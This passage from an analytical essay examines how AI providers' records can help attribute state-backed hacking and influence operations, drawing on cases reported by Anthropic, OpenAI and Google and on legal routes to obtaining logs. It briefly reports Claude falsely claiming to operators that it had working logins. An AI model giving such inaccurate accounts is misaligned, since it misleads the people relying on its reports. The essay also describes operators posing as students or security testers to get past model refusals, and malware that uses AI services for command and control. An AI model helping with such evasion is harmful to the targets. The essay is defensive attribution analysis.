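Hacktivist fronts give the state more influence over the choice of targets. In December 2025 US prosecutors alleged that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had founded, funded and directed CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn, which presented itself as a group of patriotic volunteers. They also alleged that staff of a centre established on the Russian president's orders had helped to run another group, NoName057(16). The group recruited genuine volunteers to flood websites with traffic and paid the most active in cryptocurrency. Many of those volunteers could have sincerely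 denied working for the state.

Influence operations can use people who know even less. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian campaign that ran a front research centre in Latin America, according to another Record story, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The locals who staffed the centre apparently did not know whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread so far that officials issued denials. A journalist who checked the centre would have found real employees, and questioning them might have revealed nothing about Russia.

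OpenAI also banned accounts behind an Iranian campaign that invented seven journalists. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly a hundred articles under the invented names. An invented journalist can't confess or leak documents, but an editor may expose the false identity by asking for a video call. The campaign's AI-written social media comments appear to have attracted little attention.

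### Borrowing criminals' tools and victims

A state can also use criminals' work without employing them, and possibly without their knowledge. Microsoft reported in December 2024 that Secret Blizzard, a group the US government attributes to the FSB, had used a program called Amadey in March and April of that year. Criminals had spread Amadey to many computers and generally used it to install software that mines cryptocurrency. Secret Blizzard picked out machines associated with the Ukrainian military and put its own spying software on them.

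Microsoft could not tell whether the group had paid for access to Amadey or secretly taken over the criminals' control panels. If the group paid, the criminals were suppliers who might have been able to identify their customer, but if it broke in, they were victims too. In either case, a Ukrainian technician who found Amadey could easily have treated it as a routine criminal infection and removed it without investigating further.

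There have been similar cases since. In May 2025 US prosecutors charged 16 people over DanaBot, a criminal program that had infected more than 300,000 computers. They said its administrators used a second version, which sent stolen data to a separate server, against military, diplomatic and government targets. This suggests espionage, but prosecutors did not name a government that received the data in their announcement. In November 2025 the security company Arctic Wolf described an attempt to hack an American engineering firm that had worked for a city with ties to Ukraine. The intruders came in through SocGholish, a criminal service that tricks people into installing fake browser updates. Arctic Wolf attributed the attempt, with medium to high confidence, to a GRU unit.

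The same group can also do both state and criminal work. In August 2024 the FBI and other US agencies described Iranian hackers who stole information for their government, including from targets in Israel and Azerbaijan. The hackers also sold ransomware gangs access to American organisations and helped lock the victims' files for a share of the ransom. They were deliberately vague with the gangs about their nationality.

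The FBI judged that Iran's government had probably not approved the ransomware work, because members of the group worried that the government was monitoring their cryptocurrency. Iran may therefore have been able to truthfully deny ordering the extortion but not the spying, even though the same people did both. An investigator who attributed all of the group's activity to the government, its best-known customer, would probably have been wrong about the extortion.

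### Whether a denial has to be plausible

On the traditional view, a denial fails if nobody believes it. In 1948 the US National Security Council required officials to plan covert operations so that the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" if anyone uncovered them.

Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich argue in *Grey is the new black* (2018) that many famous covert operations were open secrets, and that governments found them useful anyway. Open secrets can intimidate people in a way that perfectly hidden operations cannot. A Chinese dissident in New York who believes that Beijing reads her email may write less, even if Beijing never admits it.

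Victims sometimes have reasons to go along with an attacker's denial. Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018) describes how Soviet pilots fought Americans in the air over Korea while both governments kept quiet about it. American leaders feared that public knowledge would create pressure to widen the war. An unacknowledged cyber operation can likewise make it easier for the victim's government to limit its response.

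States also have a legal motive for seeking deniability. Michael Poznansky argues in *In the Shadow of International Law* (2020) that leaders tend to intervene covertly when they have no lawful justification for doing so openly. Admitting the operation would concede the facts and invite demands for a justification. Even an implausible denial leaves the accuser to prove its case.

Justin Key Canfil's *The illogic of plausible deniability* (2022) argues that using proxies in cyberspace may no longer be worthwhile. China's denials did not prevent the i-Soon charges, the sanctions the US Treasury announced the same day over related hacking, or the seizure of QTFY's domains. But these measures fell mainly on companies, individuals and equipment. If China cares more about keeping its intelligence services free to act than about the fate of a contractor, it may tolerate these losses.

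A government's denial can be useful even when its accuser doesn't believe it. After the i-Soon charges, according to Tucker and Kang, a Chinese embassy spokesperson suggested that the allegations were a "smear" and called for "sufficient evidence" rather than speculation. This was unlikely to change prosecutors' minds in Washington, but a third country that trades with both sides could cite the lack of agreed proof as a reason to stay out of the dispute. Arland's denial could give Belmark's neighbours the same reason, and it might also suit Belmark's prime minister if she would rather not retaliate.

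## What an AI provider's records can show

Suppose Belmark's investigators find out which AI model the contractor used, and the provider agrees to check its records. To answer Arland's denials, Belmark has to connect the account to a person, the person to an organisation, and the organisation to an order from the state. A provider can often help with the first two connections but rarely with the third.

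Most of the public examples come from Anthropic, whose September 2026 report describes dozens of cases, including many influence and surveillance operations. They involve six main kinds of record:

| Record | What it mainly helps to connect | How an operator can falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and payment details | Account to person | Borrowed identities, throwaway email addresses, foreign phone numbers |
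| Network addresses | One account to another, and sometimes account to person | Relay networks and VPNs (commercial services that pass traffic on) |
| Times of use | Person to a region or workplace | Keeping another country's office hours |
| Prompts and uploaded files | Person to organisation | Lying to the model, or uploading somebody else's documents |
| Tool calls | Account to a particular intrusion | Giving the model false results |
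| Standing instructions and memory files | Person to organisation, and occasionally organisation to state | Copying another group's files |

### Sign-up details and network addresses

An operator who expects an investigation will lie when opening an account. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the people behind three Iranian propaganda operations, which Anthropic groups as GTG-34001, registered with foreign phone numbers and connected through VPNs. Operators that Anthropic links to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards.

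Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it suspects abuse, but criminals have found ways around such checks on other services. One group, GTG-50020, lured people to fake verification pages and passed their identity documents to the real service. Once the service had verified a victim, the group took over the session. A provider deceived in this way would have the victim's passport on file and would suspect the victim instead of the criminal.

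Even false details can link accounts, and the other accounts may reveal more. Anthropic found nine accounts belonging to a team in Russia that was writing software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work, which fits Anthropic's conclusion that the team were freelancers and not a state body. The team claimed to have money from Russia's defence ministry, but Anthropic could not verify this.

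IP addresses are weak evidence on their own. The security company TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework* grades each piece of evidence from A to F for the reliability of its source and from 1 to 6 for its credibility. A custom-built program for loading malicious software gets an A2, while a single IP address gets a D4 because unrelated customers often share or rent the same one.

Two of the three Chinese police and security operations that Anthropic calls GTG-14021 used the same exit point of a commercial VPN. The shared exit point is a good reason to look for other connections between them, but innocent customers might have used it too. If an operator forgets to switch on the VPN even once, the provider can record the address of the operator's own connection, which is much more useful.

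### Times of use

An account's active hours may suggest its operators' time zone and working week, but they were better evidence when people did most of the typing. The agents run by GTG-10007, the Changsha group, kept working while the operators were away, and GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, used scheduled jobs to renew stolen access. A record of all their requests might show activity at all hours, including when the operators were asleep.

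An investigator should therefore probably concentrate on the moments when a person had to act, such as by approving an attack or rewriting an instruction. But the timing of these actions is easy to fake, because a team that needs to step in for only a few minutes every few hours can follow a Moscow or Beijing schedule without much discomfort.

Timing can also connect an account to an event. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that test-fired a guided rocket and, within hours, returned to Claude to work out why the test had failed. If a satellite had recorded the launch, the matching times would link the account to the launch site much more convincingly than a phone number could.

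### What operators type and upload

Many operators tell the model who they are. The Iranian propagandists hid their location when they signed up, then repeatedly named their cities, institutions and jobs in conversation. In another case, GTG-14020, a user compiling files on religious leaders disclosed that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state.

Other users lie about who they are. The operators of GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group that Anthropic caught in September 2025, said they worked for legitimate security firms. A user drafting plans for a Chinese anti-torpedo weapon claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector. Google reported in November 2025 that an Iranian state group it calls TEMP.Zagros had posed as a student finishing a university project.

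A user's statement about who they are is weaker evidence when they could gain something by lying. Claiming to be a student or a security tester may get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse, so such claims deserve little weight. A user who mentions a government job while asking for help with a planning document has much less to gain from inventing it. Such a user could still be trying to frame Iran, but in the GTG-34001 cases Anthropic also had documents with the institutions' branding in the footers and public sources that confirmed some of the individuals' roles.

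Uploaded files are often better evidence than what the user says. Anthropic found that one Iranian surveillance unit had given Claude the internal source code of Arman, a case-management system that probably belongs to the government. Someone with that code either works with the system's owners or stole it from them. TEMP.Zagros, the supposed student, asked Google's Gemini for help with a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google could use these to disrupt the wider campaign, and an investigator could look for the same address in a victim's logs.

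### Tool calls

A tool call is a model's request to run a program, such as one that scans a network. Records of these calls can show what an operator did with the model, whereas a prompt may show only what they wanted. During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude received much more data than it produced as text. Anthropic took this as further evidence that the model was analysing stolen information, not just writing explanations.

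An AI provider's records can connect an account to a particular break-in. If the electricity company's logs show the same commands as the provider's records, in the same order and at the same times to the second, Belmark can be fairly sure that the account was used in the break-in, but it will still not know who was using it.

The operator controls the software that runs the tools, and can send the model results from a practice network that looks like a real one. GTG-10007 needed such a network to test its attacks on copies of the products it was studying. The model's own output can also mislead an investigator. Claude's messages to the GTG-1002 operators included false claims that it had working logins. A provider that relies on such a message might report a break-in that never happened, and the best check is to ask the victim.

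### Standing instructions and memory files

Standing instructions tell a model how to behave in every session, and memory files carry information from one session to the next. Together they can resemble an organisation's office manual.

In the case Anthropic calls GTG-84002, a user loaded the same "doctrine file" into hundreds of sessions. The file described a mission to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, the Islamist movement, around the world, and named senior officials of the United Arab Emirates as the intended recipients of the work. Anthropic linked the operation to UAE government officials with high confidence. The file is unusually good evidence of a connection to a state, but it does not prove that the officials it named requested or read the work.

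Such files can also connect people whose accounts look unrelated. GTG-84006 was an influence operation aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin. The operation's members had accounts with no common infrastructure, but they used a shared AI agent with the same playbook in every workspace, including lists of banned words and approved sources. At least four members worked for the official media of the group's political wing. A committee that approved content also appeared in the files. Anthropic thought the operation was probably centrally directed but could not verify how much control there was.

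Accounts that use the same prompt may still belong to different operators, because anyone can copy a text file. One Chinese security bureau wrote a manual for its staff that included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. A contractor or a foreign hacker who obtained the manual could paste in the same prompt. One influence operator was building a course to teach others its methods, so two accounts that use those methods might belong to different students.

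Instructions that mention a government can also be misleading. The user behind GTG-14022 told Claude to play an analyst serving the Chinese government, and Claude wrote briefings recommending measures that only a state could carry out. But Anthropic concluded, with medium confidence, that the user was a contractor with government clients.

### Adding up the evidence on GTG-1002

In its November 2025 report, Anthropic called GTG-1002 a Chinese state-sponsored group but did not explain why. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, gave some of the reasons in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*:

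- The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers.
- Its targets closely matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security.
- It mostly worked "9am to 6pm like a standard bureaucrat".
- It did not work at weekends, and apparently paused for a Chinese holiday.

Klein said there was other evidence that he could not disclose.

None of these clues is conclusive, but several weak clues can add up to a strong case. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before looking at the clues an analyst gives odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance, that the operators belong to a known China-based group. For each clue, the analyst then estimates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the clue would be if the operators belonged to that group than if they did not. A ratio of 3 for the office hours means the group's members would be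 three times as likely as other suspects to keep those hours.

The analyst gives the holiday a ratio of 2, the targets 4 and the infrastructure 10. If the clues are independent, one can simply multiply the starting odds by all four ratios:

1/4 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 10 = 60

The odds are now 60 to 1, or about 98%. That looks like an excellent case, but it contains two mistakes.

The first is counting the same fact twice. People with office jobs in China work office hours and take Chinese holidays, so once the analyst knows the hours, the holiday adds little. Someone pretending to be in China would probably fake both. It is safer to treat them as one clue with a ratio of 3.

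The second mistake concerns the infrastructure. A ratio of 10 makes sense if only one group uses the servers in question. If the overlap consists of a relay network that many customers share, such as QTFY's, it shows only that the operators had the same supplier as the known group. The analyst cuts the ratio to 2. (Klein did not mention a shared relay network, so this correction is as hypothetical as the numbers.)

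| | First attempt | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Office hours | 3 | 3 |
| Holiday | 2 | Counted with office hours |
| Targets | 4 | 4 |
| Infrastructure | 10 | 2 |
| Final odds | 60 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| Probability | 98% | 86% |

The analyst has found no new evidence in the group's favour, yet the chance that it is innocent has risen from about one in 60 to one in seven.

Belmark, though, would want to know whether China ordered the operation. Suppose the analyst thinks that, if the known group did it, there is a 70% chance it acted on China's orders. The chance that the group did it on China's orders is then 0.86 × 0.7, or about 60%. The chance that China ordered the operation is somewhat higher, because a different group might have carried it out on China's orders.

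The calculation leaves out the overlap in behaviour and the evidence that Klein withheld, which would presumably raise the figure. It also leaves out any evidence against the attribution. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was odd for Chinese state hackers to use a prominent American model when they had private ones, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. If such hackers were unlikely to use Claude, its use would be a clue with a ratio below 1. Her point looks weaker now that Anthropic and others have reported several more Chinese operations that used Claude.

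### Why the state's order is the hardest thing to see

The final answer depends heavily on the 70% chance of an order. If the analyst became certain about the group, the answer would rise only from 60% to 70%. If the analyst instead learned something that raised the chance of an order to 90%, the answer would rise to 77% without any further evidence about the group. If that chance were only 40%, the answer would fall to 34%.

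Klein's published clues do little to show whether a state ordered an operation. A contractor's employees keep the same hours and take the same holidays whether the ministry has ordered the job or the firm is hoping to sell the results afterwards, as i-Soon sometimes did. The choice of targets is little more help, because a firm that steals data in the hope of selling it will choose victims that interest its customers.

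An order also usually travels through channels the provider cannot see, such as a phone call, a contract or an in-person conversation. The person who receives it may not be the one who uses the model. A junior employee who asks Claude to scan a network may have seen the order only as a line in a spreadsheet.

Anthropic is often cautious about this step. GTG-14010 used Claude to try to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria, and its priorities matched those of Chinese state security. It singled out people with relatives in Xinjiang, and using those relatives as pressure requires help from security services in China. The user also drafted brochures offering surveillance systems to government clients. Anthropic thought, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for state security and not part of the service itself.

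In exceptional cases, a provider's records contain traces of an order. Anthropic reports evidence that the Iranian surveillance units responded to requests from senior government officials. The units used Claude for analysis and engineering, so the records included some of the officials' business. The UAE doctrine file is a similar case. A provider is more likely to find such traces when people use its model for office work than when they use it only to break into networks.

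### Evidence from outside the provider

Sometimes an outsider already knows what the provider cannot see. In the Central African Republic, a Russian speaker used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the capital, Bangui. Most of it looked like the work of a local journalist. Anthropic, which calls this case GTG-04001, found the network after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner.

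Anthropic's records showed how the user ran the station. The user had Claude

- write stories with pro-Russian and anti-French talking points
- draft staff contracts demanding loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent"
- score employees' articles and recommend whom to dismiss

The user also forged documents from the national police and the defence ministry.

The outside investigators helped start Anthropic's review and independently confirmed who the people were. They had also reported that Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. Anthropic linked the user to Politology, Wagner's influence branch, which is thought to have come under the control of Russia's foreign intelligence service in late 2023. Anthropic concluded that the Russian state had directed the operation.

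Neither side could have made this case as well alone. The loyalty contracts would have looked peculiar without the station's history, which would not by itself have shown what this user did each day. The published evidence for the last step is still about who controlled Politology, and does not include an instruction from the intelligence service to broadcast a particular story.

A leaked document can also help connect an account to its operator. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account whose user was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf, and linked the account to a company called S2T Unlocking Cyberspace. Three years earlier, journalists at Forbidden Stories had found an S2T brochure in leaked Colombian military files. The capabilities advertised in the brochure closely matched those of the system being built.

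### Malicious software that calls a model

Victims can hold evidence that leads directly to an account. In July 2025 Ukraine's government computer emergency team (CERT-UA) described emails, supposedly from a ministry representative, that carried a program it named LAMEHUG. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (CERT-UA, 2025) explains that the program used an AI model to write commands, then used those commands to collect documents and details of the infected computer. Google, which calls the program PROMPTSTEAL, said this was the first time it had seen malicious software query a language model in a live operation.

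The program used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model. It sent its requests to Hugging Face, which hosts models for other people, instead of running the model on the victim's machine. A provider could therefore have records.

Malware that calls an AI model generally has to carry a way to access the model and the prompts it will send. SentinelLABS's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* points out that investigators can search for both. Someone who finds the program on a ministry's computer can extract the API key and ask the provider which account it belongs to. The provider may then be able to see when else the key was used and which network addresses the requests came from. Some of those addresses could belong to victims who do not yet know they have been compromised. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* similarly says that such requests probably leave a log the provider can investigate.

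In this case, tracing the keys would probably have led to careless developers rather than Russian spies. SentinelLABS found 284 unique Hugging Face keys across the samples, all from a collection of leaked logins that appeared in 2023. A key inside a program also isn't suspicious in itself. When SentinelLABS searched a year of files on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious software, it found more than 7,000 files containing keys for AI services, almost all of them harmless.

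The Russian link therefore rests on other evidence, most of it unpublished. CERT-UA attributed the activity with "moderate confidence" to APT28, a group it says Russian special services control. Google names APT28 without that qualification. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) notes that CERT-UA did not give its reasons.

A better match came from an espionage case that Microsoft investigated in the same month. Intruders had been inside an organisation's network for several months, and one of their programs communicated through an OpenAI service for building AI assistants. According to Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025), the program used the service as a dead drop, collecting encrypted commands and leaving encrypted results there without querying the model.

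Microsoft gave its findings to OpenAI, which identified and disabled a key and an account that it believed the intruders had used. The program was designed to create an entry in the account named after each infected machine, so the account could have contained a list of victims. There were no conversations with a model to read. Although the companies had connected a victim to the account, neither publicly named the intruders or said whose account it was.

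### Where the records run out

A stolen key breaks the connection between an account and the person using it, but the person's targets and methods may still be recognizable. When the criminals of GTG-50020 stole an AI company's keys, they automatically moved their work from their own keys to the stolen ones. A provider that compares the old and new accounts may notice that one customer has continued another's hacking campaign.

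Resellers cause a different problem, because one account can contain many people's work. Anthropic found one reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. An investigator who assumed the account belonged to one person would attribute all of those customers' work to a single suspect. Another service, for life scientists, sent requests through an arrangement under which the provider does not keep their content, so an investigator might have had no messages to read.

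Some people do not know that they are using the provider's model. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek, two Chinese AI companies, secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One of its customers, probably connected to the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of surveillance footage from Chengdu. The prompt contained good evidence about the customer, but the account was Moonshot's, and its apparent location was wrong for both Moonshot and the customer.

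The records also end when the work leaves the provider's systems. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic could describe how the consultant designed it, including the removal of a check for a warrant. But the system runs on local models, so banning the consultant did not shut it down, and Anthropic cannot see whose calls the service now monitors.

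The client behind an influence operation is often unidentified. Anthropic traced one operation, GTG-54002, to LKM Company, an advertising agency in France. The agency used Claude to write and rewrite articles for about 70 invented news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The operation also used more than 250 fake accounts on X to comment on the articles, which seem to have drawn little attention from real people.

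The evidence for the agency's role was strong. The sites looked independent but shared a technical setup that led back to one operator account. On 11 September 2025, several of them published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

The operation changed the politics of its articles to suit whoever was paying. It published 318 articles about Congo, which typically supported the Congolese government, and many of its early followers on X were fake accounts with ties to the country. This gives some reason to suspect that the government was the client, though a mining company, a politician's supporters or a businessman seeking favour could have wanted much the same articles. Anthropic thought that one or more customers had an interest in the conflict, but it could not confirm who they were and found no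 evidence that any government had directed the work. Anthropic's records do not include LKM's invoices, which might settle the question.

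## How a provider's finding can be checked and used

Nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the records behind its findings unless the company shares them or a court orders it to. Security teams checking their own networks, and governments deciding whether to accuse China, mostly have to rely on what the company publishes. In November 2025 many security researchers thought it had published too little.

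### The dispute over GTG-1002

Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, contained no indicators of compromise. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) explains that this bothered security researchers because, without indicators, a company that feared it was a target could not search its own logs for the intruders.

The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a security consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Another specialist complained that readers could verify very little of it. CyberScoop reported that Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber defence agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wanted details such as prompts, code samples and failures. Her request is harder to meet than the request for indicators, because a prompt that worked for one group of hackers may work for another.

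The report gave no grounds for blaming China either, and The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) points out that the report did not name the organisations the hackers had targeted. Indicators alone would not have supported the accusation, because they might show a company that GTG-1002 had been in its network, but not whom the group worked for.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the company had given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. It did not want to share them with the public. Anthropic had already banned the group's accounts, so the hackers knew that somebody had noticed them. This weakens the usual argument for secrecy, which is that intruders can learn from a public list which servers and tools to abandon. The secrecy probably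 hurt small companies without sharing agreements more than it hurt the hackers.

China denied the accusation the day after Anthropic published it. The transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), records Lin saying that he was not familiar with the specifics, that the accusation was groundless and unsupported by evidence, and that China opposes hacking. The ministry would probably have denied the accusation anyway, but the report contained no evidence for Lin to rebut.

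### What Anthropic changed in 2026

The September 2026 report is easier to check because Anthropic lists indicators for several operations, such as the attackers' network addresses and domains. An organisation can search its old logs for a connection to a listed address even if the group keeps rebuilding its malicious software, as the Russian group GTG-20006 did.

The report also describes methods in enough detail for others to compare them with their own cases. GTG-20006 broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. It changed their settings so that guests' devices connected to the group's servers, where it tried to trick guests into installing spyware. Microsoft had described the same method in July and, as Martin reports, linked it to part of Midnight Blizzard, which Anthropic also suspected. Anthropic knew of Microsoft's work, so the two findings may not be fully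 independent. Even so, agreement between two companies that see different parts of an operation is better evidence than one company's stated confidence.

Anthropic's wording now varies more with the evidence. It writes that the Changsha operators were "likely" living there, and that its attribution of GTG-20006 is "consistent with" public reporting. It had outside confirmation about the radio station in Bangui, and it states without qualification that the Russian state directed that operation.

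The report has no overall figures on misuse, and Anthropic's separate study of banned accounts covers only the hackers the company caught. Readers therefore can't tell whether the many Chinese cases reflect how often Chinese groups misuse Claude or how closely Anthropic looks for them.

### What a provider stands to gain or lose

Some critics distrusted Anthropic's motives as well as its evidence. The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. He told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating the senator. LeCun had his own interest in opposing such regulation, since Meta published open-weight models.

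A provider can gain publicity from a report on misuse. Hackers' use of Claude for difficult work also advertises Claude's abilities. Anthropic ended its November 2025 report by arguing that the same abilities make the model crucial for defence, and added that its investigators had used Claude extensively on the case.

Anthropic also has a stake in policy towards China. Two days after it published the September 2026 report, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for continued limits on sales of advanced chips to China. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger". A Chinese spokesperson responded to the essay by condemning "fearmongering". In the report, Anthropic also accuses two Chinese competitors, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models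 (The Next Web, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*). Anthropic reported on Russians, Iranians, Emiratis and a French advertising agency too. Its interests don't make its findings false, but outside confirmation matters most when a finding helps the company that made it.

A provider with government customers has a reason not to publish findings about them. The Pentagon takes part in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's security programme for selected organisations, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*. If Anthropic found that an American agency was running a covert operation through Claude, it could lose an important partner by publishing the case. The nine influence operations in the September report came from Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe, and none came from the United States. Perhaps there was no American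 operation to find, or American agencies used other tools, but an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic found one and decided not to publish it.

Lawyers may also advise a provider to say nothing. If it writes that it watched a group for three weeks before banning it, the victims learn when the company knew about the group, which could matter if they sue.

A provider's interest in publicity and China policy may lead it to exaggerate some cases, while its customers and lawyers may keep it from disclosing others. A reader therefore can't correct for the provider's interests simply by discounting everything it publishes.

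### How security firms check one another

Security firms have faced similar suspicions since February 2013, when the American firm Mandiant accused Unit 61398 of the Chinese army of hacking 141 companies over seven years. Mandiant's report, known as APT1, came with technical appendices that defenders could use. According to Eichensehr's *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* (2019), private accusations tend to be faster and more detailed than governments' and cover more kinds of operation, including spying on human rights activists. They are also good marketing for the firms that make them. The US government reportedly supplied some of Mandiant's information, so outsiders could not easily tell how independent the accusation was.

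Firms partly make up for this by checking one another. In June 2016 CrowdStrike, which the US Democratic Party's national committee had hired to investigate a break-in, blamed the Russian government. Other firms, including Mandiant, soon agreed. The US government followed in October, and its prosecutors charged Russian intelligence officers in July 2018. Britain, Australia and New Zealand also blamed Russia that autumn. Eichensehr calls this checking among firms a sort of ad hoc peer review, because a firm can improve its reputation by confirming or debunking a rival's finding.

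The method works when several firms can examine the same evidence. CrowdStrike's competitors could study the malicious software themselves, but Anthropic's competitors could not read GTG-1002's prompts.

Security firms can sometimes find signs of AI use from the victim's side. In October 2025 Volexity reported that a suspected Chinese group was using language models. The firm had not seen any prompts, but inferred this from the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and from some nonsensical decisions, according to The Stack. It also published indicators. If a provider then found an account whose activity matched them, its records could confirm that the group had used a model, and Volexity's evidence could confirm that the account was involved in real attacks.

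### Getting the records by law

A government can also obtain a provider's records through the courts. Suppose the provider in the Belmark case is American. Belmark's police should first ask for the records to be preserved, because they may be deleted within days. Under US law, a government agency can require a communications or cloud company to keep its existing records for 90 days, and can extend this for another 90 while it seeks a court order. Belmark can ask the American authorities to make the request on its behalf.

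The legal authority police need next depends on the type of record. In the United States, investigators can usually get a customer's name, payment details and connection times with a subpoena. They generally need a warrant to get the content of messages, which means convincing a judge that the account probably contains evidence of a crime. The main statute dates from 1986, and courts have not fully settled how it applies to conversations with an AI model.

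Belmark's judges can't simply order the company to hand over the contractor's prompts, because US law generally forbids communications and cloud companies from giving message content directly to a foreign government. Belmark would have to send a request under a legal assistance treaty and wait for American officials to obtain a warrant, which often takes months.

The CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, changed two parts of this system:

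- American authorities can demand data that a company under US jurisdiction controls, even if it stores the data abroad.
- Countries that sign an agreement with the United States can send orders for serious crimes directly to American companies. Britain and Australia have such agreements.

If Belmark belongs to the European Union, it can also try the e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets authorities in one member state send an order directly to a provider's representative in another. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. The regulation covers non-EU companies that offer services in the EU. However, an American company might object that US law forbids it to comply, and a court in Belmark would then have to consider the conflict.

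The regulation also may not cover every AI service. It covers services that process users' data only if storage is a defining part of the service. A chatbot that saves a user's conversations probably qualifies, but it is less clear whether API access to a model does when nothing is saved for the customer.

These are powers for criminal investigations. Belmark's police could use them to pursue the contractor's two employees, but its foreign ministry could not use them merely to decide whether to blame Arland.

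Besides access, the legal route has the advantage that someone outside the company examines the evidence. The FBI presented its case against QTFY, the hacking supplier in Nanjing, to a judge in an affidavit that described accounts, dates and payments. A defence lawyer or journalist can check such a document for mistakes far more easily than a company's statement of high confidence.

### What deletion destroys

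A preservation request can't bring back records that the provider has already deleted. Many providers keep business customers' messages for about a month, and keep messages longer if their safety systems flag them. Belmark's electricity company noticed the odd connection only weeks after the theft. If the provider deletes ordinary messages after 30 days and the police make their request on day 40, the prompts may be gone unless an automatic system flagged them at the time.

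Under a zero-retention contract, the provider agrees not to store a customer's prompts or the model's answers after delivering the answers, sometimes with an exception for suspected abuse. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this. The provider would probably still have billing records and the times and sizes of requests. These could show that the contractor's reseller was busy on the night of the theft, but not what anyone asked the model to do.

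A court can stop a company from deleting its records. In May 2025, a US judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero-retention contracts, because it had no record of their messages to keep.

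Banning a customer can also cut off evidence. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts as it identified them over ten days. This protected potential victims, but the company could no longer observe the operators, who could move to another model. The police might have preferred to watch for longer, at the risk of more people being harmed.

### When a court can trust a log

If Belmark gets the records and charges the contractor's employees, their lawyers will ask whether the log is genuine, who has handled it and what it means.

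To show that nobody has altered the file, the provider can calculate its hash, a short code that changes if even one character does. If Belmark's copy has the same hash a year later, it is the same file. The hash can't reveal changes made before it was calculated, so the provider should calculate it as soon as it exports the records.

The court will also want a record of custody, which lists everyone who held the file, when they received it and what they did with it. US federal rules let a qualified person certify in writing that a system produces accurate records and that a copy matches the original, so an engineer may not have to appear in court just to authenticate the log.

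Somebody may still have to explain what the record means, including whether the recorded time shows when a request arrived or when the model finished answering, whether that time is in Belmark's time zone or California's, and whether two people can use one account at once. A wrong assumption about any of these could lead someone to identify the wrong employee as the user.

The witness would also need to know how the provider analysed the data. Since Anthropic's investigators used Claude on the GTG-1002 records, a defence lawyer could reasonably ask whether a person had checked Claude's conclusions against the original entries. The lawyer may also ask how the provider spotted the account. The provider won't want to answer in public, because other hackers could use the answer to avoid detection. Prosecutors might then have to rely on evidence from the victim's network, or drop part of the case.

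### Whether current rules would have caught these operations

Anthropic chose to publish its cases. Governments have also written or proposed rules that make companies identify customers or report incidents, but most of these were not designed for espionage. This is how four of them would apply to Arland's theft of the network plans:

| Rule | Status | Would it have caught the theft? |
|---|---|---|
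| US identity checks for cloud customers | Proposed in January 2024; not enacted as of March 2025 | It might have identified whoever rented an American server, but probably not whoever used the model |
| US rule on remote access to advanced chips | In force since 19 November 2026 | No, because the contractor used too little computing power |
| EU AI Act, incident reports on the most powerful models | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Probably not, unless the stolen files contained personal data |
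| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No, because nobody died and the damage was too small |

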